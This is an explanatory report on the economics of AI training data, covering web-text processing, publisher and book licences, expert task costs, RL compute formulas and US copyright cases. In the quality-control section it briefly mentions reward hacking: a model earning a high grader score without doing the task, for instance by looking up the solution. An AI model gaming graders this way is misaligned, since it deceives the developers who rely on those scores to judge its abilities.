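# What training data costs: pricing web text, licences, expert work and simulated data in AI training budgets

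## What a training-data bill contains

Training data is the material an AI model learns from: text, images, recordings, worked examples, ratings, and tasks with a way to score the answer. Developers take some of it free from the web and pay for the rest, and even the free part costs money to collect and clean. Estimates of what AI models cost have mostly left out this spending. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) counts chips, servers, networking, energy and research staff, and lists data acquisition among the potentially significant costs it omits.

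Public figures for training data costs are scattered and uneven. A figure counts as disclosed if the buyer or seller published it, as reported if it comes from journalists or interviews, and as derived if somebody calculated it from other figures.

### The stages of training

Language models process text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. In pretraining, the first stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of existing text. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens more likely. Post-training, which covers all later training, uses examples to imitate, ratings of answers, and graded tasks to shape the model's abilities and behaviour.

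*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an open project in which the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence pretrained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. In a "mid-training" stage, the team continued the same guessing exercise on 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including long documents and transcripts of models using tools. Post-training started with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. The team trained five specialist copies this way, in areas such as search and scientific reasoning, and merged them into one model. It finished with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good examples, on 330 billion tokens.

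Other developers order the later steps differently. *Rufus-Air* (2026) starts post-training with supervised fine-tuning, then uses RL on reasoning, coding and tool use, and ends with RL from human feedback for qualities that no automatic grader can check. Mid-training has become common in coding models, and *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) lists four that use hundreds of billions of tokens for it. Mid-training is hard to classify in a budget because its computing cost grows with the token count, as in pretraining, but ordinary pretraining corpora contain almost no transcripts of agents at work, so somebody has to produce them.

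### Where the data comes from

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a form that follows European Union rules, lists the data sources for the company's model Claude Opus 5. Anthropic trained the model on more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. The company ticked nearly every box on the form: public datasets such as Common Crawl (a free archive of web pages), its own web crawler, commercially licensed works, other private datasets, user conversations, synthetic data, and "acquired physical texts". The form has no box for prices or RL environments.

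Five sources of data matter most for pricing. Web text is whatever text a crawler can collect, and it supplies much of the data for pretraining. A licensed corpus is a body of text, images or records that a developer uses under a contract with its owner. Expert annotation is paid work by specialists who write, grade or correct examples, mostly for post-training. An RL environment is a simulated setting, such as a copy of a website or a code repository, in which a model attempts tasks. Synthetic data comes from a model or simulator and is used at every stage of training. The pipelines behind *K2-Horizon* produced roughly 10 trillion tokens of it for pretraining alone.

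AI companies also acquire training data from user conversations, through an exchange that no invoice records. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) describes this exchange as implicit: a company offers a free or subsidised service and takes the right to train on what people type.

Commercial demand has been moving towards data for post-training. According to 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an account of the Chinese and American data business, suppliers that once sold labels now build tasks, environments and verifiers.

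### The parts of the bill

| Part | What the money buys | When it falls due | How it grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights | Permission to train on somebody's work | Once, or every year of a licence | Fixed for an archive, per item for books or images |
| Labour | Hours of writing, grading and correcting | As long as production continues | Per item |
| Collection and storage | Crawling, scanning, bandwidth, disks | Set-up once, running costs monthly | With volume |
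| Filtering | Removal of duplicates, junk, illegal material and test questions | Again for each new corpus | With volume, after a fixed cost for the filters |
| Generation compute | Running a model or simulator to make data | Once per batch | Per item, after a fixed cost for the pipeline |
| Quality control | Review, repeat solving, testing of graders | Once per batch, more if items fail | Per item |
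| Legal risk | Lawyers, settlements, damages | Irregularly, sometimes years later | With the number and strength of claims |

Average costs can mislead when part of the cost is fixed, because the average falls as the number of tasks grows. If an environment costs F to build and each task in it costs v to write, the average cost per task is F/n + v for n tasks. With invented figures of $30,000 for the environment and $500 for each task, the average is $30,500 if there is one task and $600 if there are 300.

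An invoice for labour usually covers more than wages. Mercor, which recruits lawyers, doctors and other specialists to train models, pays those contractors about two thirds of its revenue, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which relays a report by the news site The Information. At that ratio, a developer pays about one and a half times the advertised wage (derived). The rest covers recruiting, supervision and the vendor's profit.

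Generation compute is easier to measure, as long as the developer can count tokens. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), which compared human and synthetic data on equal budgets, used open-weight models partly to price every generated token at a fixed rate. It found that human labels cost orders of magnitude more per sample than synthetic ones.

Quality control is the part of the bill that buyers most easily underestimate. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI labs for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, and one founder said quality control was harder than finding experts. Managers have to check that contractors aren't secretly using chatbots to do the work, and test each grader against reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task, for instance by looking up the solution. Rejected items raise the cost of the good ones,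 so the useful figure is cost per accepted item, which is total spending divided by the number of items that pass. If a developer pays $10,000 for 100 tasks and $2,000 to review them, and the reviewers reject 20, each usable task costs $150, compared with a purchase price of $100.

Developers are not billed for legal risk until someone makes a claim. Much web text is under copyright, and *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) cites lawsuits by newspapers, authors and music publishers over its use. A careful budget would include the probability of losing multiplied by the likely payment. Neither number is easy to estimate, and inspecting the data does not help much because, as Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out, a buyer cannot tell from a file whether the seller had the right to sell it.

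### Why the price need not follow the cost of production

Economists call a good non-rival if one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Data is mostly non-rival, unlike an apple. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that digital goods are costly to create the first time and free to copy afterwards.

Data can be reused, and both buyers and sellers take advantage of this. The K2 Team trained four of its six models on a single corpus of 22 trillion tokens, so the data cost per model depends on how many models use the corpus. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) assumes that a lab uses each RL task five times across research and production runs. Most licences are non-exclusive, so the owner of an archive can charge several developers for the same files.

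The owner of an existing archive can accept less than it cost to create, because supplying another copy costs almost nothing apart from any business lost to the resulting model. The buyer will pay no more than the data is worth to it, or than a substitute would cost. The final price depends on bargaining, the law, and what data the buyer already has.

Web text is the extreme case. Kandpal and Raffel estimated what it would cost to pay people to rewrite the datasets behind 64 language models. They assumed 30 words a minute and $3.85 an hour, which they chose to keep the estimate low. For every model, the estimate was still at least ten times the cost of training, while the developers had paid the original writers next to nothing. The estimate measures the labour that went into the text rather than a likely market price, since no developer would commission trillions of words at random.

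Production cost matters more for data that doesn't exist yet, because a vendor will start writing tasks only if it expects its sales to cover the wages. It can spread those wages over several customers unless the contract is exclusive. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive contract costs roughly four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one.

Data is non-rival, meaning one company's use leaves it intact for others, but it can still lose value. It goes stale, test questions lose their value once they leak into training sets, and a buyer's advantage shrinks when competitors buy the same files. Buyers also cannot judge a dataset's quality without seeing it, and a seller who shows it has given away a copy, so part of what buyers pay a known vendor is for trust.

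### The units of price

Sellers price model output by the token, books by the work, news archives and social-media feeds by the year of access, expert work by the hour, and RL data by the task or the environment. They price songs and images individually and video by the minute. Chinese developers also buy recorded work sessions one at a time. The number of tasks in an RL environment varies widely. Barber and Denain note that a copy of a spreadsheet program might support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often holds just one.

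Converting everything to tokens does not solve the problem. For example, $5,000 would license one non-fiction book at the rate HarperCollins reportedly agreed with Microsoft. A 70,000-word book is about 93,000 tokens, so the licence would cost about 5 cents a token.

The same $5,000 could pay a lawyer to write training tasks. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports job advertisements at that wage. Adding a vendor's share at Mercor's ratio brings the cost to about $600 an hour, so $5,000 buys a little over eight hours. If the lawyer writes four tasks in that time, each with 1,000 words of instructions and scoring rules, the result is about 5,300 tokens at 94 cents each, roughly 17 times the price per token of the book.

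But a model can attempt each task many times. If it makes 64 attempts at each of the four tasks, and each attempt runs to 500,000 tokens, the tasks produce 128 million tokens of practice. Counting those tokens instead lowers the price of the same purchase to 0.004 cents a token, less than a thousandth of the book's. A yearly licence is even harder to price per token, because the contract may state neither how many tokens the owner will deliver nor what the developer may keep when the term ends.

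### Two formulas for compute

Data has to be weighed against the computing that it goes with, and two approximations are enough for most purposes. The first gives the number of arithmetic operations in pretraining:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimation* derives its formula by counting about six operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. If the developer runs through the data twice, the tokens count twice. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for any given token, only the active ones count. The formula leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text, so it underestimates the computation for very long documents.

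The largest model in *K2-Horizon* has 23.6 billion active parameters. Pretraining it on 15.1 trillion tokens takes about 2.1 × 10^24 operations (derived as 6 × active parameters × tokens). Chips in large training runs typically reach 30–50% of their peak speed. If each chip has a peak of 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% of it, pretraining would take about 1.5 million chip-hours, or $3 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Pretraining is most of the final training run, the computation that produces the released model. R&D compute also includes experiments and failed attempts, and Cottier and colleagues put the total at 1.2 to 4 times the final run.

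For RL the quantity of interest is usually money:

compute cost = tasks × rollouts per task × tokens per rollout × price per token

A rollout is one complete attempt at one task. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) use a similar formula in their study of how to divide RL compute: problems per batch × rollouts per problem × number of iterations. This gives the total number of rollouts, which can be converted to dollars by multiplying by the average number of tokens per rollout and the price per token. If a task is repeated in a later iteration, it is counted again.

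The standard worked example comes from Erdil and colleagues. It assumes 64 rollouts of 500,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens, so one task costs $480 in one run and $2,400 over five uses. The inputs deserve some suspicion. The researchers' company builds RL tasks, and they use the result to argue that labs should pay more for each one. The 500,000 tokens were a forecast, made in August 2025, when they put the average for frontier tasks at around 100,000. The $15 was the public price of output from xAI's Grok 4. They defend it as an opportunity cost, since the lab could have sold the same computing to customers, but a lab with spare chips might put its own cost at a tenth of that, which would reduce the $480 to $48.

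Even the lower figure is large compared with pretraining, where the assumptions above imply about 20 cents of computing per million tokens. A lab can waste tens or hundreds of dollars each time it trains on a broken RL task, but almost nothing on a bad web page that gets through the filters.

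## Pricing web text

Developers pay most authors of web pages nothing, so the price of web text is largely the price of turning pages into a clean corpus:

cost per token = (collection + processing) ÷ tokens kept

The price of web text depends as much on the number of tokens kept as on the spending, because a strict filter can discard more than 90% of the text it receives.

### From crawl to corpus

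Most open corpora start from Common Crawl's free snapshots of the web. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) documents how Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, turned 96 of these snapshots into a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. A developer that wants other pages has to run its own crawler and pay for servers and bandwidth. If the sites try to block bots, it may also hire a scraping service. Advanced services charge up to $22.50 per 1,000 pages, according to TollBit (2026), which licenses publishers' content to AI developers and so gains if scraping looks expensive.

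The snapshots contain the raw code of each page. Hugging Face's team used a program called trafilatura to extract the text, and a blocklist to remove adult sites. A small classifier then scored the language of each page, and the team kept pages that scored at least 0.65 for English. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that about 40% of documents pass that test, and describes a multilingual corpus made from the other 60%. A team can therefore pay for extraction once and use the text for both corpora.

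A developer that needs text in only one rare language can avoid most of that bill by searching Common Crawl's index before downloading any pages. *UnifiedCrawl* (2024) estimates that filtering the whole index costs under $4, using one rented server for less than a day. A cloud query service would be faster but cost hundreds of dollars.

The software then applies rules that remove repetitive or garbled pages and searches for near-duplicates with an algorithm called MinHash. It cuts each page into short overlapping runs of words, converts each run into a number with a scrambling formula, and records the smallest number. Repeating this with many formulas produces a list of numbers that serves as the page's signature. The share of numbers that match between two signatures is roughly the share of word runs the two pages have in common, so the software can find near-copies without comparing the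 full text of every pair of pages.

Hugging Face made FineWeb-Edu, a stricter version of FineWeb, using a classifier for educational quality. Running a large model over all 15 trillion tokens would have been expensive, so the team used Llama-3-70B-Instruct only to rate a sample of pages, then trained a cheaper classifier on those ratings. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), keeping pages that score 2 or more leaves 5.4 trillion tokens, and keeping those that score 3 or more leaves 1.3 trillion.

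Many of those tokens are copies, because the team removed duplicates within each snapshot but not between snapshots. A page that stayed online for years could appear many times. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) estimates that only 0.2 trillion of FineWeb-Edu's 1.3 trillion tokens are unique. Its own corpus, deduplicated across all 99 snapshots, has 4.4 trillion unique tokens of web text.

### A worked example

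FineWeb reports extracting 15 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots. The budget below is an estimate, and all its inputs except the token counts are assumptions. It assumes that each snapshot holds 2.5 billion pages, or 240 billion in all, and that reading the files is free because the developer works in the data centre that hosts them. Chips have the same peak speed and $2 hourly rent as in the earlier pretraining estimate.

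| Item | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | 0.05 seconds of one processor core per page, at 4 cents a core-hour | $133,000 |
| Rules and deduplication | Half as much as extraction | $67,000 |
| Quality classifier | 100 million parameters, 2 operations per parameter per token, 15% of peak speed | $11,000 |
| Storage | 60 terabytes for a year, at $20 per terabyte a month | $14,000 |
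| Test models | 25 models of 2 billion parameters, each trained on 350 billion tokens at 40% of peak speed | $146,000 |
| Staff | Five engineers for a year, at $300,000 each | $1,500,000 |
| Total | | $1,871,000 |

The estimate includes test models because nobody can tell whether a filter helps by reading a few pages. Hugging Face's team compared FineWeb with other public corpora by training a model on 350 billion tokens from each. On these assumptions, choosing the filters costs much more than running the classifier, and staff cost more than all the computing. If extraction, deduplication and classification each cost ten times as much, the total would only double.

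The same spending gives very different unit prices depending on which tokens count as usable.

| Tokens kept | Quantity | Cost per million (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| All of FineWeb | 15 trillion | 12 cents |
| FineWeb-Edu, lower threshold | 5.4 trillion | 35 cents |
| FineWeb-Edu, higher threshold | 1.3 trillion | $1.44 |
| FineWeb-Edu, higher threshold, unique text only | 0.2 trillion | about $9 |

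For comparison, the computing to pretrain the largest K2-Horizon model cost about 20 cents per million tokens. Bulk web text costs less than the computing used to train on it, but good, unique web text can cost more. The last row somewhat overstates the cost, since a second copy of a good page still has some training value. Because Hugging Face gives FineWeb away, other developers pay only to download, store and refine it.

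### Blocked crawlers

A site's traditional defence against crawlers is robots.txt, a file that tells them which pages to leave alone. OpenAI published instructions for blocking its crawler, GPTBot, in August 2023. According to *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025), the number of sites with rules for GPTBot rose from zero to almost 125,000 within that month and reached 578,000 by November.

Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary. TollBit found that 30% of AI bot scrapes in the last quarter of 2025 bypassed explicit robots.txt rules, as Digiday reported. For the first half of 2026, TollBit found that about 15% of identified page-fetching agents in Europe reached pages that sites had disallowed, according to PPC Land (2026). These figures can't show a trend because the first is a share of scrapes and the second is a share of agents. The second also excludes training crawlers.

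Cloudflare carries traffic for more than a fifth of the web. Since July 2025, it has blocked AI training crawlers by default on domains new to its network.

Blocking adds little to the unit price. If it removed a fifth of FineWeb's tokens, the cost per million tokens would rise from 12 cents to about 15 (derived), because the staff and test models would cost the same. Losing the text itself is more serious, especially recent text, since older snapshots would still contain copies made before a block imposed in 2026.

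Blocking crawlers also affects some developers more than others. Most leading AI companies use separate crawlers for search and for training, so a site can admit one and refuse the other. Google uses a single crawler for both, and a site that blocks it risks disappearing from Google's search results. In effect, sites give Google access to their text in exchange for search traffic. Cloudflare estimates that Google can reach about twice as much information as other leading AI companies (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, *Content Independence Day, one year on*).

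### Charging by the page

Cloudflare launched Pay Per Crawl in July 2025 as an alternative to blocking. A site can allow a crawler, block it or charge it. If the site charges, the crawler must state in its request that it will pay. Otherwise it receives a standard "402 Payment Required" response with the price, as Cloudflare explained at the launch. Cloudflare bills the AI company and passes the money to the site. It charges for repeat visits to the same page, but not for failed requests.

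The minimum price in November 2026 was $0.001 a page (Rijo, 2026, *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page*). A crawler's operator pays for every page fetched, including those the filters later reject. On the page count assumed above, FineWeb kept about 62 tokens for each page in its snapshots. At the minimum price, 240 billion pages would cost $240 million, or $16 per million tokens kept (derived). The total is nearly 130 times the whole budget in the worked example.

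A real bill would be smaller. Conroy reports in *Making AI search smarter* that more than half of the crawl traffic from well-behaved bots goes to pages that have not changed since the last visit, and a paying developer would try to skip those. If it skipped half the pages, and only the sites behind Cloudflare, a fifth of the web, charged, the bill would fall to $24 million, or $1.60 per million tokens. Even that is about 13 times the rest of the budget. The minimum fee is still far below the top price for scraping, 2.25 cents a page, so paying the owner of a heavily defended site could be cheaper than scraping it.

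Until crawlers pay it, a minimum price on Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl is weak evidence of what web text sells for. Early adopters among publishers included Condé Nast, TIME and the Associated Press, according to EMARKETER's *Cloudflare marketplace lets websites charge AI bots for scraping*. But sixteen months after launch the service was still in closed beta, and Rijo notes that Cloudflare had named no crawler that pays through it and had not published what share of the payments it keeps.

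TollBit's uptake is also hard to judge. For its report on the first half of 2026, it analysed traffic from 3,906 publishers, according to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*, but some of them may have earned nothing. TollBit wrote in April 2026 that publishers "aren't getting paid". Really Simple Licensing (RSL), an open standard launched in 2025, lets a site publish machine-readable terms, including a fee per crawl or per answer. Like robots.txt, it works only if crawlers obey it or somebody enforces it. The largest publishers mostly negotiate licences directly.

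### Training and live answers

AI companies fetch web pages both to collect text for training models and to look things up while answering users' questions. Only the cost of collecting training text belongs in a training budget, but news coverage of payments to publishers often doesn't separate the two.

A fee per fetch doesn't suit training or search very well. An AI developer can fetch a page once and use it in every later model, and a search service can pay once, store the page and serve thousands of answers from the copy. Cloudflare has therefore been turning Pay Per Crawl into Pay Per Use, in which AI companies report when they use a publisher's content and pay accordingly. Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026) announced a beta version on 30 September. The first two partners, announced in July, were the AI search companies Ceramic.ai and You.com. Ceramic.ai pays when a publisher's page appears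 in its search results, and You.com lets AI agents buy individual pieces of premium content when they need them. Neither arrangement came with a published price, according to PPC Land.

Cloudflare's chief executive says OpenAI also pays for hints that tell its crawler when pages have changed (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*). These hints save wasted visits, so OpenAI is paying for cheaper crawling, not for the text. These newer schemes mostly put a price on search and freshness, so their receipts, if Cloudflare ever publishes them, would be little help in estimating the price of training data.

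Measurements of crawler traffic differ on which purpose is growing faster. Weiss and colleagues put training at 52% of crawler requests on Cloudflare's network in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025. TollBit recorded a fall of around 15% in training crawls between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while traffic from bots that fetch pages for live answers rose by around 33%, according to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*. The security firm HUMAN attributed 67.5% of AI-driven traffic to training crawlers but said that share was shrinking (Fortune, 2026). The three companies monitor different websites and measure against different totals, so a forecast of crawling costs shouldn't rest on any one company's figures.

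### What the writing would cost

None of the costs so far includes payment for writing the text. Kandpal and Raffel estimated that cost for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They assumed a wage of $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries, and a writing speed of 30 words a minute, which is towards the slow end of ordinary typing but leaves almost no time to think. At that wage and speed, writing the text would cost about $1,600 per million tokens, or $24 billion for a corpus the size of FineWeb (derived).

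They found that the datasets would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training, which they priced by Cottier and colleagues' method. The body of the paper gives a ratio of 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, the second of which is above the headline range. A high ratio can simply mean that the developer spent little on training. If two companies use the same text and one spends half as much on computing, its ratio is twice as high, although the writers did the same work for both.

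At these deliberately low rates, a 70,000-word novel costs $150. The Encyclopaedia Britannica costs $85,560, but its publisher invested $32 million in the 15th edition, excluding printing. The New York Times Company's chief executive said in an interview covered by PPC Land (2026) that the company spent close to $2 billion in a year on about half a million works. That averages $4,000 a work (derived), compared with about $2 for a 1,000-word article at Kandpal and Raffel's rates.

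Duplicates, by contrast, raise the estimate, because the method prices a dataset by its size and so counts every copy of a page. Counting only unique text would lower the estimate for FineWeb-Edu by about 85%. This correction is large, but much smaller than the gap between $2 and $4,000.

The main objection is that replacement cost is neither a market price nor what a buyer would pay. Owners of existing text can accept less than it cost to write, and a developer that faced a bill of $24 billion would use less text and repeat what it had. Kandpal and Raffel cite research in which models were trained on the same data four times with little loss of quality, and they call for "price-optimal" models that divide a fixed budget between data and computing. With text at $1,600 per million tokens and computing at 20 cents, such a model would train on far less new text than today's models do.

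Kandpal and Raffel accept that a dataset can also be valued by its market price or its benefits, but they chose the cost of production because they wanted to know what developers owe the writers. The market price is a poor guide to that, since it is close to zero largely because developers took the text without asking. Buyers' willingness to pay is not much better, because it measures what the text is worth to the developer, not what the writers put in.

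Calculating what the labour behind web text is worth doesn't settle whether AI companies owe anything for it. Kandpal and Raffel maintain that companies building lucrative products from other people's writing should pay for it, but they also give the opposing case. In their example, a software engineer reads a blog post, uses it to speed up an employer's product and wins a promotion. Hardly anyone would say that the engineer owes the blogger money. If training a model is like that, AI companies owe writers nothing, however much labour went into the text.

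They also concede that full payment would favour the richest developers. Eight of the ten companies they examined had a dataset whose estimated cost exceeded 10% of annual revenue, and for three of them the cost exceeded their entire annual revenue. They suggest royalties to spread the payments over time. But a developer that wanted to pay would first have to find the writers, and most web pages do not name their author in a form that software can read.

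## Pricing licensed corpora

A licence often gives a developer cleaner files and a feed of new material, as well as permission to use an archive. Most contracts are secret. Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a tracker on a public relations trade site, lists more than 40 deals, but only about one in five has a dollar figure. Those figures come mostly from the largest publishers, so their average would overstate what a typical owner earns.

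### How to read a deal

A licensing deal's total price is hard to interpret without knowing how many years it covers. *Pay Us for Our Content* (White, 2026) relays a report of a €40 million deal between Google and the Belgian publisher Mediahuis. That would be €20 million a year over two years, or €8 million a year over five. If a price is reported as "up to" some amount, that amount is a maximum, and the seller may receive less. Some of the payment may also come as credits for using the developer's models. A dollar of credit costs the developer less than a dollar, because the credit is valued at list price and the developer pays only the cost of the computing.

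Contracts also differ in whether they grant training rights, display rights or both. Display rights let a chatbot quote, summarise or link to an article in its answers. As with crawling, only the training part belongs in a training budget:

yearly training cost = (cash + cost of supplying credits) × share of the fee that pays for training

The largest publisher deal on record is OpenAI's with News Corp, from May 2024. The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported a value of more than $250 million over five years, including credits, or about $50 million a year. If a fifth of that is credits, and providing them costs OpenAI 40% of list price, the deal costs OpenAI $40 million in cash and $4 million in computing each year. Neither company has published how much of the fee pays for training. If half does, $22 million a year belongs in the training budget; if a tenth does, the amount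 is $4.4 million.

Outsiders can't always tell what a deal is for. Davies (2026) writes in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* that Meta signed deals with seven publishers in December 2025 to incorporate their content into its Llama model. Everything-PR describes the same deals as supplying real-time news to Meta's chatbot, with links back to the publishers.

| Deal | Date | Price | Use |
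|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI | May 2024 | Over $250 million for five years (reported) | Display, and improving OpenAI's products |
| News Corp and Meta | March 2026 | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years (reported) | Chatbot answers and training |
| The New York Times and Amazon | May 2025 | $20–25 million a year (reported) | Alexa, a shopping assistant and Amazon's own models |
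| Reddit and Google | February 2024 | About $60 million a year (reported) | Training and search |
| Times of India's publisher and OpenAI | September 2026 | About $5 million a year (reported, unconfirmed) | Not stated |
| Indian Express Group and OpenAI | September 2026 | About $3 million a year (reported, unconfirmed) | Not stated |
| Condé Nast and Meta | November 2026 | No figure; several years | Not stated |
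| Associated Press and Anthropic | November 2026 | No figure (deal itself reported, unconfirmed) | Live election results |

News Corp has sold licences to Meta and Apple since it signed with OpenAI, so OpenAI's licence is evidently not exclusive. For an exclusive licence, OpenAI would have had to pay enough to replace the income from both later buyers. Based on the reported figures, News Corp could collect up to $100 million a year from OpenAI and Meta for largely the same journalism.

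Reddit is the only seller in the table that has disclosed the total value of its data contracts. According to Quartz, its share prospectus valued them at $203 million over terms of two to three years. Google reportedly pays $60 million a year, which would account for $120–180 million of that total.

The unit price Amazon pays depends heavily on how much text it may keep for training. Its fee of $20–25 million a year comes to $40–50 for each of the half a million works the New York Times Company produces annually, or around 1% of what the company says it spends on each. If each work were a 1,000-word article, Amazon would be paying $30,000–37,500 per million tokens (derived). If it could also train on 20 earlier years of similar output, the first year's fee would be about $1,600 per million tokens.

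The newest deals are poor evidence of the price of training text. In November 2026, OpenAI signed deals with Groupe Figaro and the media division of the luxury group LVMH, on undisclosed terms. Google now pays more than 400 publications through a pilot for its news products but hasn't said how much. According to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), Rob Kelly, who has logged those 99 deals, finds that training is becoming less prominent in them. Sellers' revenue figures don't always isolate AI licensing either. Davies reports that People Inc., which calls its Meta contract "all-you-can-eat", took in $52.7 million of "licensing and other" revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but that figure includes money from Apple News.

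Deals for scholarly and picture archives are better evidence of what a corpus costs, because the archives' owners have little breaking news to sell. The academic publisher Wiley made two AI deals, for $23 million and $21 million, Quartz reports. Informa, which owns Taylor & Francis, received $10 million from Microsoft for initial access and expected more than $75 million from AI deals that year. Shutterstock earned $104 million from AI licensing in 2023, and its finance chief said individual contracts with large technology companies were worth $25–50 million.

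### Books

Book prices are easier to compare because books can be priced by the title. HarperCollins reportedly agreed to license books to Microsoft for three years at $5,000 a title, split equally between author and publisher. At about 100,000 tokens a book, that is $50,000 per million tokens. A developer that had to renew the licence to train later models would pay $15,000 a title over nine years.

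People often cite Anthropic's settlement with authors as a second price. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) gives about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books, or $30,000 per million tokens. But the money settled claims over pirated books and did not buy permission to train.

Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic's training on the plaintiffs' books was fair use, the defence in US copyright law that permits some copying without consent. He also found that the company had infringed copyright by saving more than seven million pirated books in a "central library" that it would not necessarily use for training, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). Anthropic settled before a trial over damages for the piracy. The settlement ended claims over past conduct and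 required the company to destroy the pirated files. Unlike a HarperCollins licence, it gave no right to train on the books in future.

The $3,000 figure is based only on works that met the settlement's conditions, such as timely registration with the US Copyright Office. Divided across all seven million pirated copies, the $1.5 billion comes to about $214 a copy.

Alsup treated lawfully bought books differently. Anthropic had bought millions of print copies, many second-hand, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and thrown away the paper. Alsup held that this was also fair use because each scan replaced a copy the company had paid for and Anthropic didn't share the files outside the company. Under that ruling, a developer needs to buy only one copy of each book and scan it.

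As a rough estimate, a used copy costs $8 with delivery, scanning 300 pages at a cent each costs $3, and handling and text recognition cost $2, for a total of $13 a book.

| Route | Per book | Per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| HarperCollins licence for three years (reported) | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Anthropic settlement, per listed book (disclosed) | About $3,000 | $30,000 |
| Anthropic settlement, per pirated copy (derived) | $214 | $2,140 |
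| Buying and scanning (derived from assumed costs) | $13 | $130 |

Even at five times the cost, scanning would be far cheaper than a licence. But scanning doesn't work for material that nobody sells in print, such as Reddit discussions or a database behind a paywall, and it depends on other courts agreeing with Judge Alsup.

### What US courts have decided

Williams (2026) concludes in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that US courts haven't settled whether AI training is fair use. In a fair use case, a judge weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the market for the original. Purpose and market effect have mattered most in the AI cases.

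Two days after Alsup's ruling, another Californian judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled that Meta's use of books by 13 authors to train Llama was fair use. He called the use highly transformative, so the authors had to win decisively on market harm, but they had offered no evidence of it. PayAuthors, a site that tracks these cases, therefore describes the result as tied to that record (*Kadrey v. Meta*, 2026). Chhabria thought that large numbers of machine-written books could harm the market even if none of them copied a particular work. Alsup had rejected that idea, so a plaintiff who could prove such harm might win before Chhabria but lose before Alsup.

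The only appeals ruling so far went against the developer. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit upheld Thomson Reuters' victory over Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had used summaries of legal points from the Westlaw database to train a rival search tool. According to Brinsa's *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026), the court held that 2,243 of the summaries had copyright protection and that Ross's use of them was not fair use. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the copyright holding on the issue of merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect words when there are very few ways to express the idea.

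Ross's product competed directly with the source of its data and did not generate text. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, though lawyers expect other plaintiffs to try the court's reasoning soon. The ruling binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but the main chatbot cases are in New York and California.

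The most expensive case is in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is considering requests to decide without a trial whether OpenAI's training was fair use. He has accepted 56 briefs from outside parties (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The US government supports OpenAI. The news publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works and want damages for each article (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). At the usual statutory minimum of $750 each, damages would come to $8.1 billion (derived).

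OpenAI disputes both the number of works eligible for damages and the harm. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises OpenAI's filing, which challenges the registration of millions of articles and the claim to separate damages for each. US law treats all the parts of a compilation as one work, so if Stein treated each day's newspaper as a compilation, thousands of articles could yield only a few dozen awards. On harm, OpenAI says its expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in a sample of 20 million conversations.

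Music publishers are suing Anthropic in California over the lyrics to 499 songs. The judge appeared open to a fair use defence at one hearing (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*) but called the company's arguments "slippery" at a later one (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*).

A fair use victory would not protect a developer from every claim over its data. In Reddit's case against the search company Perplexity, the judge found it plausible that Perplexity had conspired to get around access controls (Tobitt, 2026, *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest*). Such claims, like those over pirated books, concern how a company obtained the text.

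### License or litigate

A developer that cares only about expected cost should take a licence when:

fee < chance of a claim × (chance of losing × award + defence cost) + value of better access or quality

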